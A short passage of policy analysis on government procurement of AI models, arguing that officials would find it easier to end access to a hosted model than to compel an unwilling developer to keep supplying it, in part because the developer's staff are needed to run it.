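The opposing argument is that officials would have to prove less to end access to a model than to compel its supply. A contracting officer can terminate a contract for convenience without proving that the model is unsafe, and a developer will rarely win a challenge. An official who wants to compel supply would probably need Commerce's help to apply a Cold War statute to an AI service that its developer has withdrawn, and would then have to defend the result in court without any public precedent.

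Compelled supply also depends on the developer's staff. This matters less here than it would under an order to remove a model's refusals, because running an old model takes far fewer people than retraining it. But someone still has to fix outages and watch for attacks, and the engineers who know the system best could resign. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it did not trust the company to keep Claude working, and a commander who forced an unwilling developer to run a model would face much the same risk.

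These are strong reasons to expect an agency to give up a hosted model before trying to compel access to one. They don't apply to a copy on the agency's own network.
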